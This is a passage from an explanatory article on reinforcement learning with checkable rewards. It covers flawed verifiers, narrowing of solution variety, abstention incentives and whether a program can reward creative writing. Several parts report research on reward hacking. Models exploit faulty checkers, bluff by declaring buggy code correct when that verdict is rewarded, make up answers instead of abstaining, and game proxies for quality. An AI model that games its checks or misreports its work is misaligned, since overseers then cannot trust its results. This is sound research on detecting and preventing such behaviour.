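Helff and colleagues changed the names before checking, which is a form of invariance check. Such a check alters something that should not matter and tests whether the answer still works. It stopped the listing of trains without anyone having to recognise a list. But the designer must know of a change that leaves every good answer valid, and the right change depends on the task. For example, changing names would not help with a checker that accepts answers that are off by one.

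Combined verifiers, in which a language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejects, mainly address false negatives. Huang and colleagues found that the second check raised the share of correct answers recognised by about 3 percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Xu and colleagues trained a small model for the second check, which raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer.

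The second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot remove the first checker's false positives and may add its own. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for checking, it became more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool when used to train a policy. Accuracy on a fixed set is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a verifier will be during training.

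Developers can look for such weaknesses before training by fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many unusual inputs to expose bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated flawed responses to simple tasks and ran each through a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. Any response that only the faulty verifier accepted indicated a possible loophole. The faulty mathematics verifier, which accepted any response containing the right number, passed 83% of wrong responses.

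Ray then added checks one at a time to see which mattered most. In one set of 120 wrong mathematics responses, the faulty verifier accepted 100. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to 0. For code, the faulty verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs because it counted printed text as a correct result. Checking the value that the program returned cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0. Ray planted these bugs and did not train a language model. The experiment therefore shows that fuzzing can find simple faults, but not that it prevents reward hacking in practice.

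An audit before training can also help developers predict problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with where false positives later appeared in training. Arunkumar and colleagues instead measured how often a verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted whether training would lead to padding, stall, cause a milder loss or go well.

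That is compatible with the finding that error rates before training are a poor guide to the outcome, because Arunkumar and colleagues measured how the verifier's errors changed the ranking of responses, which an overall error rate does not capture. Their method also relied on knowing the true reward exactly, which is possible for few tasks.

Once training has started, the verifier's own records cannot reveal its false positives. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the same verifier accepts the same responses. In one, all the accepted responses are correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The rewards are identical, so training runs the same way and leaves the same records, however much data is collected from the verifier.

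Developers therefore need independent evidence of correctness. Moya and colleagues audited selected responses to check whether they were correct, then used the results to adjust the training updates. In a language model experiment where the reward had been rising while correctness fell, this adjustment reversed the trend.

Evidence for such defences is still narrow. Of the 58 studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviewed, only seven tested defences against learnable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In one of those tests, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty arithmetic checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step rescued most of the runs that had stalled. The run that rewarded "python" still collapsed, and preventing that required the perfect checker on every second step.

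## What training on checkable tasks leaves out

Even a checker that never makes a mistake rewards only what it checks. Critics often call RLVR narrow for this reason, but "narrow" can refer to four separate problems. Training may neglect skills that earn no reward. It may make the model succeed more often at problems it can already solve without adding new abilities. It may reduce the variety of the model's solutions, and it may teach the model to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know.

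### Skills that earn no reward

R1-Zero learned from accuracy and format rewards alone. It nearly matched the finished R1 on the AIME but was far worse at following instructions and answering general requests. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both models and for three intermediate versions of R1 (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3).

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
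|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

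IF-Eval measures how often a model follows every instruction in a prompt, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use general requests, and an AI judge compares the model's response to each request with another model's response.

The final stage of R1's training, the only one to use reward models for general requests, raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points, more than any other stage. But Dev1, which DeepSeek built by training the base model rather than R1-Zero on a few thousand good examples, scored 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, Dev1 led R1-Zero by 23.4 points, while the final stage added 16.7. The examples may therefore have mattered about as much as the reward models did.

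The AI judges may also overstate the final gain. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on choices made by DeepSeek-V3, prompted in ArenaHard's judging format. R1 may have learned partly what AI judges prefer, and these scores don't show how much of the gain human readers would notice. The table has no scores for the base model, so it can't show whether R1-Zero's training weakened these skills or just left them undeveloped.

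In a smaller experiment by Alam and Rastogi, a model dropped a requirement that earned no reward. The task was to pick the largest possible set of activities that don't overlap in time. The standard method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, so the researchers tried rewarding only a correct sort. The model then gave the sorted list as its final answer, including activities that overlapped, and its accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero. It could recover if they switched to rewarding correct answers after 10 updates, but not after 30.

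Developers can fill some of these gaps by choosing more varied tasks. The training for Tülu 3, for example, included instructions that a program can check, like those in IF-Eval. Writing is harder to add. DeepSeek's researchers say that dependable rewards for it are difficult to build, and for tasks like it they relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

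### New abilities or more frequent successes

A higher score after training can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same problems more often. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its tries, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first on 10% of its tries and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of its tries and never solves the second. The table shows the average pass@k for the two problems.

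| Tries per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one try, but given enough tries, the untrained model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256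 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. As further evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's responses, although they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast raised pass@k at every k they measured.

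A model with 256 tries can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the school problems that the models found hardest. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25.

Lucky guesses mattered much more in Alam and Rastogi's scheduling task, where the answer is a whole number no larger than 16. Their base model gave the right number at least once in 256 tries on almost every problem. When they also required the right list of activities, it succeeded at least once in 256 tries on about 14% of problems, compared with 64% for the trained model. By this stricter measure, training greatly extended what the model could do. Training brought no such gain in finding the longest increasing subsequence, where the model relied on shortcuts.

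Another objection is that most training runs are too short. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment called ProRL, in which prolonged training extended a model's abilities on puzzles its base model did poorly on. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics. Gains like these could still come from making rare successes more frequent.

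Sun and colleagues ran a clearer test with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during pre-training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries at each. The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test case, because every reward was 0.

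The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its programs passed, and later switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what repeated sampling could find, at least on one family of puzzles where partial credit can guide it.

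In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) overcame the same obstacle with help from a stronger model. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 of their five models by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds of training, each beginning with fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. The result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the new solutions came from the stronger model.

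Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspect that the usual order of training causes the narrowing. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pre-training, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on one written solution per problem, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. However, their base models often overtook the trained models only at values of k above 32, and Bansal and colleagues did not test values that high.

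By late 2026, the evidence suggested that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that two things matter before this training begins: whether the model can carry out the separate steps of a solution, and whether it ever puts them together. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both.

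Three small models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each. Reinforcement learning left two at zero and raised the third to 47.6%. The third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, so reinforcement learning had some correct answers to reward.

Qu then fine-tuned the models on 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B had been stuck at zero, but reinforcement learning now raised its pass@1 from 6.4% to 45.2% and its pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%. With 300 examples, the model already had a pass@64 of 89.3% before reinforcement learning, and most of the further gain was in pass@1. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve or mainly make it more reliable, depending on what the model can already do.

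Ordinary short runs seem mostly to draw out abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. Before training, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Longer training modestly improved its reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how training changes models internally, found that training refined reasoning patterns from pre-training and did not create entirely new ones. These experiments used fairly small models, and the leading companies' much larger training runs may behave differently.

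Making existing successes more frequent is also harder than it sounds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They first tried to get the same gain without training, by favouring responses to which the base model already assigns high probability when sampling. This helped a little on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on the AIME.

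They then built a hybrid that used the base model's top-ranked next token unless the trained model's was different, in which case it used the trained model's. Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens came from the trained model this way, yet its accuracy reached 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the model when to use such words, along with many ordinary choices of wording that no simple rule captures.

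### Loss of variety

The trained model in this experiment also led the base model by 8 to 10 points with up to 64 tries per problem, but at 256 tries the two were level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. A likely reason is that the trained model's responses had become more alike.

Accuracy rewards can reduce the variety of a policy's solutions even when the checker works perfectly. Suppose a policy solves a problem by one method on 30% of its tries and by another on 2%. A group of 16 responses will not include the rarer method about 72% of the time, and the update then reinforces only the common one. When both methods appear, each correct response gets the same advantage, but the common method usually gets more total credit because more responses use it, so the gap between the two widens. Once every response in the group is correct, the reward does nothing to bring the rarer method back.

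Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of variety by counting the different openings (the first 300 characters) among a model's 16 responses to the same problem. The average was 15.6 for the base model and 3.2 for the trained one. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Some of that fall results from higher accuracy, since a problem can have many wrong answers but usually only one right one.

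Sampling more randomly does not fully reverse this loss. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its output was as random as its base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

A model can become more accurate without losing this much variety. The hybrid was almost as accurate as the trained model on a single try but averaged 9.7 different openings. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, about 6 points more than the trained model (95% confidence interval: 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but less certain. Choosing one model or the other for each whole response gave no such advantage. The hybrid runs both models at every token, so it is better suited to studying the problem than to everyday use.

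A user who wants one correct answer may prefer the more predictable model. In the scheduling task, Alam and Rastogi took the most common answer among 256 responses to each problem. Training raised the share of problems on which that answer was correct from about 24% to 68%. The loss of variety matters more when people want many different attempts, as in a search for a difficult proof, and in creative writing, where sameness is itself a fault.

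### Guessing, bluffing and abstention

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives a model no incentive to say it doesn't know. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" receives nothing. If a group of eight responses contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", GRPO gives "I don't know" the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.58, which makes the model less likely to say it.

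Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers and giving 0 for abstaining, which means declining to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a penalty based on t, the confidence a model should have before it answers:

reward for a wrong answer = −t / (1 − t)

A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 3 points when t = 0.75. The table shows the average reward for answering. Answering is worthwhile only when this average is above 0.

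| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Experiments confirm that plain accuracy rewards discourage abstention. *KARL* (2026) found that these rewards made models more accurate on short factual questions but eliminated abstention, so the models often made up answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects they had been trained on. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and their training may have differed in other ways.

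Penalties can also teach models to abstain on every question, as often happened when *KARL* used a fixed penalty. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several other research groups have run into this "abstention trap".

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple rule for predicting when training will end this way. Suppose "I don't know" always pays b, a correct answer pays r, and the model is right on a fraction p of the problems it answers. Answering pays more on average when:

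p × r > b

When the small model answered school mathematics problems, it was right about 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the rule predicts that the model will keep answering when "I don't know" earns 0.5 and will stop when "I don't know" earns 0.8.

The same rule predicts when a model will learn to bluff about code. In one example, a function should return a term of an arithmetic sequence, but someone has changed n − 1 to n − 2. The model can report a bug and give an input that exposes it. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, the function returns 7 instead of 9, and a program can confirm this. Or the model can declare the function correct, which tests can never fully confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded this verdict without running any tests, to represent bugs that real tests would miss, so a model that bluffed by calling a faulty program correct was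 always rewarded.

They tested the rule in seven settings involving code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Whenever p × r exceeded b at the start, the model was giving the honest response at the end, although some runs first drifted towards bluffing. Runs below the threshold usually collapsed, but a few just below it recovered because the model became better at earning the honest reward. In one logic setting, all four runs close to the threshold recovered. Four matching runs that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, all collapsed.

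Rewarding models too heavily for finding bugs also caused errors. When p × r was three times b, the two coding models labeled only about half of the correct programs as correct. In one of the logic settings, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, which suggests that the model could still tell which answer was right. All the models were small, and the researchers deliberately built the loophole into the reward.

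Guessing may be easier to fix than the other problems, because a program can detect "I don't know" as easily as a number. *REIN* (2026) rewarded abstention only when none of a model's sampled attempts was correct. This cut its measure of made-up answers by 58% to 72%, while the models still answered 86% to 91% of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced made-up answers in two small models without a severe loss of accuracy.

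*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) left abstention out of the reward and instead rewarded models for reasoning more efficiently. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four model families.

### Transfer to other skills

Training on mathematics and code could still improve other skills indirectly, for example by teaching a model to plan or to check its work. In R1's training, the step from Dev1 to Dev2 consisted of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The AIME score rose by 15.0 points, while IF-Eval rose by 0.3, AlpacaEval by 5.7, and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concluded that this training had little influence on benchmarks of user preference.

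Scores on some knowledge tests improved more, from 74.1 to 83.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 17.8 to 28.2 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But R1-Zero had already scored 30.3 on SimpleQA, so the gain there may only have recovered what the fine-tuning for Dev1 had lost. Multiple-choice gains like the one on MMLU-Pro can also come partly from changes in layout, as Lyu found with other models.

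Bansal and colleagues measured how training on mathematics affected performance on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left their small model's scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on written solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average.

Transfer works better between closely related tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. Some training problems had a rotating container and others had a rotating object. The model could then handle problems in which both rotated, and it improved on smaller containers with more frequent collisions. It did poorly when a problem required a new kind of insight, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever.

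DeepSeek's results offer only indirect evidence about writing. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero wrote poorly because its training focused on reasoning tasks, and it credits R1's writing ability to the general examples added before Dev3. None of the benchmarks in its stage-by-stage comparison tests fiction or poetry. The closest are AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which use an AI judge to score how well a model handles general requests.

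## Whether creative quality can be checked by a program

DeepSeek's researchers had no rule for rewarding good prose when they trained R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they write that dependable reward models are "difficult to construct for certain tasks, such as writing". They expect machines trained with reinforcement learning to surpass humans on tasks that a verifier can evaluate well, but call the rest an open challenge.

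DeepSeek had the same difficulty with its previous model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls hand-coded feedback impractical outside areas such as mathematics and programming, where external tools can check the result. For other requests, DeepSeek had V3 vote on the quality of responses, guided by written principles.

Other researchers start from the same position. *Writing-Zero* (2025) places mathematics and programming at one end of a spectrum and creative writing at the other, because a story has no reference answer and people judge it by preference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that open-ended writing "admits no such verifier". Both papers propose using trained models to provide the reward. Whether a simpler check could work depends on what creative quality is.

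### Originality and value

Most psychologists define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, though they use various terms for "valuable", such as "useful", "effective" or "appropriate to the task". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) illustrates why novelty isn't enough with a meaningless string of letters, which may be new but is worthless. Kant similarly warned that there can be "original nonsense".

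Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), and the philosopher Margaret Boden add surprise as a third condition. Other philosophers drop the condition of value, arguing that even a torture device that fails at its purpose can be creative. The dispute matters little for training, since a developer wants stories that are good as well as new.

Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn the two-part definition into a formula, with each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

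creativity = value^a × originality^b, where a + b = 1

With equal weights, this is the square root of value times originality. A well-made but clichéd story with a value of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1 scores 0.3, while a plain average would give it 0.5. The string of letters scores 0 however original it is, because its value is 0.

For some mathematical tasks, a program can compute both numbers. Kim and Runco describe a system in which algebra software first tests whether a solution meets the problem's constraints. A solution that breaks one gets a value of 0, and the rest are scored by how well they perform compared with other valid solutions. The program then rewrites the solution in a standard form and measures how much it differs from stored earlier solutions. A short story has no similar constraints that would make it valuable if it met them, so someone still has to supply the formula's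 number for value.

The formula's score also depends heavily on which conditions are included. Kim and Runco suggest an optional factor for the maker's intention, which they set to 0 for anything that AI produces alone. Used as a reward, this version would give every response from a policy the same score, so the policy would learn nothing from it under GRPO.

"Value" is too broad a word for writing. A story can succeed or fail in at least four ways:

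- **Originality** is how far the story departs from what people have already written.
- **Craft** is control of language and form, including rhythm, structure and point of view.
- **Effect on readers** is what the story does to them, such as making them laugh or want to read on.
- **Obedience to the brief** is whether the story is what the user asked for, such as a ghost story of 500 words set in Lisbon.

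A model can improve in one of these qualities without improving in another. In *RLMR* (2025), a model trained only on a reward for writing quality raised its writing score from 6.14 to 6.35, but its accuracy on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that larger models gave more effective responses without exploring a wider range of ideas.

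Readers can also rate the same text differently on different qualities. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short literary texts in Persian. Ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.58 with originality but only 0.33 with emotion. Rewarding one quality can therefore leave another unchanged or make it worse.

A program can check much of the brief by counting words and searching for a required phrase. The other three qualities are difficult to check.

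### No answer key and no test suite

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post a premise and others reply with stories. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that these replies can be very different and equally valid. For example, a writer could turn the premise that a lighthouse keeper receives a letter addressed to the previous keeper into a comedy, a murder mystery or a quiet story about loneliness. If a developer stored the comedy as the reference answer, a checker would reject the other two for being different, and scoring them by the words they share with the comedy would be no better.

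A program can sometimes check a task that has many good answers. For example, one set of tests can check very different programs, because the task specifies what any solution must do. Anyone who argues that a program can't check the quality of stories therefore also has to claim that nobody can write equivalent tests for them.

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley gave a classic argument that no list of plain features, however long, can guarantee that an aesthetic description is true. Anyone can confirm that a novel has many characters and takes place in a manufacturing town, but it takes some sensitivity to notice that the characters never come to life or that an episode strikes a false note.

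Sibley compared words such as "delicate" with two other kinds of word. A shape is square if it has four equal sides and four right angles, so a checklist is enough to decide. "Intelligent" has no fixed checklist, but each of a person's abilities counts only in favour of calling them intelligent, and with enough of them nobody can deny it. No number of such features is enough to show that something is delicate, because the same pale colours and slim lines can make one vase delicate and another insipid. In poetry, regular metre and rhyme can give one poem its power and make another monotonous.

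Sibley argues that greater precision does not help, because quality depends on how the features of a work combine. The exact shade that makes one picture succeed may spoil another. A program that adds points for good features and deducts them for bad ones would need each feature to have much the same effect wherever it appears.

Scores from an AI judge provide some evidence against that assumption. In *What is Good*, Moëll (2026) had DeepSeek R1 give five famous passages scores out of ten, then damaged each passage in several ways and had R1 score it again. Replacing the author's distinctive voice with a generic one lowered the score of the Virginia Woolf passage by 5.7 points and that of the George Orwell passage by only 0.4. A fixed deduction for a generic voice would therefore be wrong for at least one of them. This illustrates Sibley's point but doesn't prove it, because the study used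 only one passage per author and had no human ratings of the damaged versions.

Sibley also imagined a person with no taste who studies what other people admire and works out some rules. This person would often be right, but a slight change in an object could make the rules fail without warning. A verifier built from features that usually accompany good writing can fail in a similar way. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it also reinforces texts that have the features without the quality.

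Sibley limited his argument to particular qualities, such as delicacy, and set aside overall merit. He allowed exceptions, since people may rightly call one glass more delicate than another simply because it is thinner. He also thought that people learn aesthetic words from examples instead of rules, and trained reward models learn from examples too. His reasoning is therefore strongest against checks that a programmer writes by hand. A trained model might pick up combinations of features that nobody could list, although it could still resemble the person who guesses.

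### Different readers and earlier stories

The right reward for a story may also depend on who reads it, whereas the sum of the primes below 20 is 77 for every reader. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), observed that a reader might favour the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. He considered such differences blameless and saw no standard that could settle them.

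A developer could choose one audience or reward whatever most readers prefer. But majority preference doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three readers rank the three lighthouse stories as follows.

| Reader | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | comedy | mystery | quiet story |
| Ben | mystery | quiet story | comedy |
| Carla | quiet story | comedy | mystery |

Suppose three readers compare a comedy, a mystery and a quiet story. Ana and Carla prefer the comedy to the mystery, Ana and Ben prefer the mystery to the quiet story, and Ben and Carla prefer the quiet story to the comedy. A reward that gives each story a single score must contradict at least one of these majorities. This case is extreme, and readers often agree that one story is better than another, but it shows that single scores can fail to match majority preferences even when every reader is consistent.

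Originality creates a different problem because it depends on what already exists. A program might reward a plot twist for being rare:

reward = 1 − share of stored stories that use the same twist

If 10 of 1,000 stored stories use a twist, the reward is 0.99. Training then makes the twist more common, and the policy writes another 9,000 stories with it. If the program adds these to its collection, 9,010 of 10,000 stories use the twist and the reward falls to about 0.10. If the collection stays fixed, the reward remains 0.99 even though the policy now uses the twist routinely.

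Updating the collection stops the repetition but keeps changing what earns the reward. The policy can switch from one twist to another that happens to be rare, whether or not the new one is good. An accuracy reward has neither problem, because a correct answer remains correct however often it is repeated.

Some kinds of originality can't be determined from the text alone. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also developed calculus, because Newton did not copy it. A program can search for earlier examples of a story, but a match doesn't show whether the writer knew them. A developer could at least search a language model's training data, but a close match wouldn't show how much the model had taken from it.

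### An empty sonnet, a copied masterpiece and a repeated story

Three imaginary responses show how these difficulties would affect a reward.

A program with a pronunciation dictionary can check a sonnet's form by counting syllables, locating stresses and comparing line endings. It would give full marks to a policy that wrote fourteen lines of flawless iambic pentameter with perfect rhymes and nothing of interest in any of them. Such a poem meets the user's request and shows one part of craft, but rewarding it this way is much like giving a format reward to nonsense inside the right tags.

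The same program would reject some good poems. Shakespeare's Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines, and Sonnet 145 has eight syllables per line instead of ten. Loosening the rules to accept them would not help the program distinguish a good poem from an empty one.

A policy could also answer a request for a short story by copying one of Chekhov's word for word. The story is superbly crafted and may move new readers, but the policy has contributed nothing. Kim and Runco's formula gives it 0 because its originality is 0. This is the easiest of the three cases to catch, since software can search for long passages that match existing text. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) describes one such measure, the Creativity Index, which scores a text by how much it overlaps with writing on the web. A policy could reduce the overlap by changing the names and rewording each sentence while keeping Chekhov's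 plot.

An AI judge might even favour the copy. Moëll found that when R1 rated 30 texts, its written reasoning identified the author or the work in six cases. The four literary passages R1 recognised averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the only one it didn't recognise, by James Baldwin, got 8. Moëll also wrote new passages in the styles of the five literary authors. Over repeated runs, these averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. The gap may partly reflect the authors' fame, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were also worse.

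Finally, suppose the policy learns one excellent plot, in which the lighthouse keeper turns out to have written the letter himself, and reuses it in new words whenever a prompt allows. Each version could pass the search for copied text and delight a reader who had never seen the others. The repetition becomes apparent only when someone reads many of the stories.

A reward that scores one response at a time cannot detect that a model is repeating the same story. If all the responses in a group tell it equally well, they receive equal rewards, which do not discourage the repetition. A developer could subtract points for similarity within a group, but the program would have to recognise the same plot in different words. It would also need to allow for detective stories and retellings of myths, which share plots by design.

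### Candidate proxies

A useful proxy for creative quality has to be practical to compute millions of times, rise and fall with quality, and keep doing so while a policy learns to raise its score on the proxy. Each of the usual candidates fails at least one of these conditions.

| Proxy | Cost of scoring a new draft | What a high score is evidence of | How a policy could raise it without writing better |
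|---|---|---|---|
| Metre, rhyme and length | very low | the text keeps to a form | fill the form with stock phrases |
| High probability under a language model | low | the wording is predictable | write clichés |
| Low probability under a language model | low | the wording is unexpected | write nonsense |
| Likeness to admired texts | low | the text shares features with good writing | copy or imitate |
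| Readers' votes | several people's time | those readers liked it | learn what wins quick approval |
| Sales | publication and months of waiting | people bought it | imitate recent bestsellers |
| Prizes | up to a year, with few winners | a jury preferred it | write to the jury's known taste |

Probability looks promising because language models compute it anyway. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is high when a text surprises the model:

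perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* uses perplexity as one measure of creativity, on the idea that creative writing is less predictable. But a string of random tokens has a far higher perplexity than any good story, and rewarding low perplexity instead would favour the most predictable sentences the model can produce. A developer could aim for a value in between, but a policy could reach it by inserting odd words into clichés.

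A program that rewards resemblance to great novels gives its highest score to a copy, while the Creativity Index rewards text for not resembling earlier writing. Combining the two measures requires deciding which resemblances are good, which is much of a critic's work.

Another measure in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* counts how often a text repeats common sentence patterns, such as an article followed by a noun and a verb. Fewer repeated patterns indicate more varied syntax, but scrambling the word order might also reduce them. Readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from word and sentence length, are no better at measuring creative quality. Moëll found that news reports scored at a twelfth-grade level and the literary passages at about a seventh-grade level, although R1 rated the literary passages higher. Rewarding difficulty would therefore favour the news reports, while rewarding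 simplicity would favour any text with short words and sentences.

Votes, sales and prizes come closer to measuring what matters because they record what people did with a text. Their main weakness as rewards is that publishing millions of stories and waiting for the results would be too slow and expensive. A developer could train a model on existing books to predict sales, which would make each check quick and inexpensive, but the reward would then be an estimate, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

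These records also reflect things other than quality. In the Reddit data that Fein and colleagues collected, the longer story had more votes in 65% of pairs, so a policy trained on the raw votes might have learned to write longer stories. Stories posted earlier also had more time to gather votes. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the later story had won, and removed pairs until wins were balanced between longer and shorter stories. Sales figures would need similar corrections for advertising and the author's fame.

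Modarres and colleagues provide the best evidence for simple measures. They estimated originality from how unusual a text was, both in general and for its topic. They estimated the range of ideas from clusters of related words, and depth of development from variety of vocabulary. These measures matched human ratings about as well as the best AI judge they tested, or better, at much lower cost.

This result shows that a program can measure some aspects of creativity, but not enough to serve as a verifier for stories. Many of the texts were only one sentence long, and the measures do not cover emotion or attractiveness, on which AI judges also did badly. The researchers also did not train a policy to raise the scores. A policy rewarded for varied vocabulary could learn to swap in synonyms without making its stories more creative.

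### Hume's critics and the test of time

A check on a story's quality can be right or wrong only if taste is more than personal preference. Hume argued that it is, because some people judge writing better than others. He thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. For Hume, the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have sound sense and delicate taste, have judged many works and compared them with one another, and are free of prejudice.

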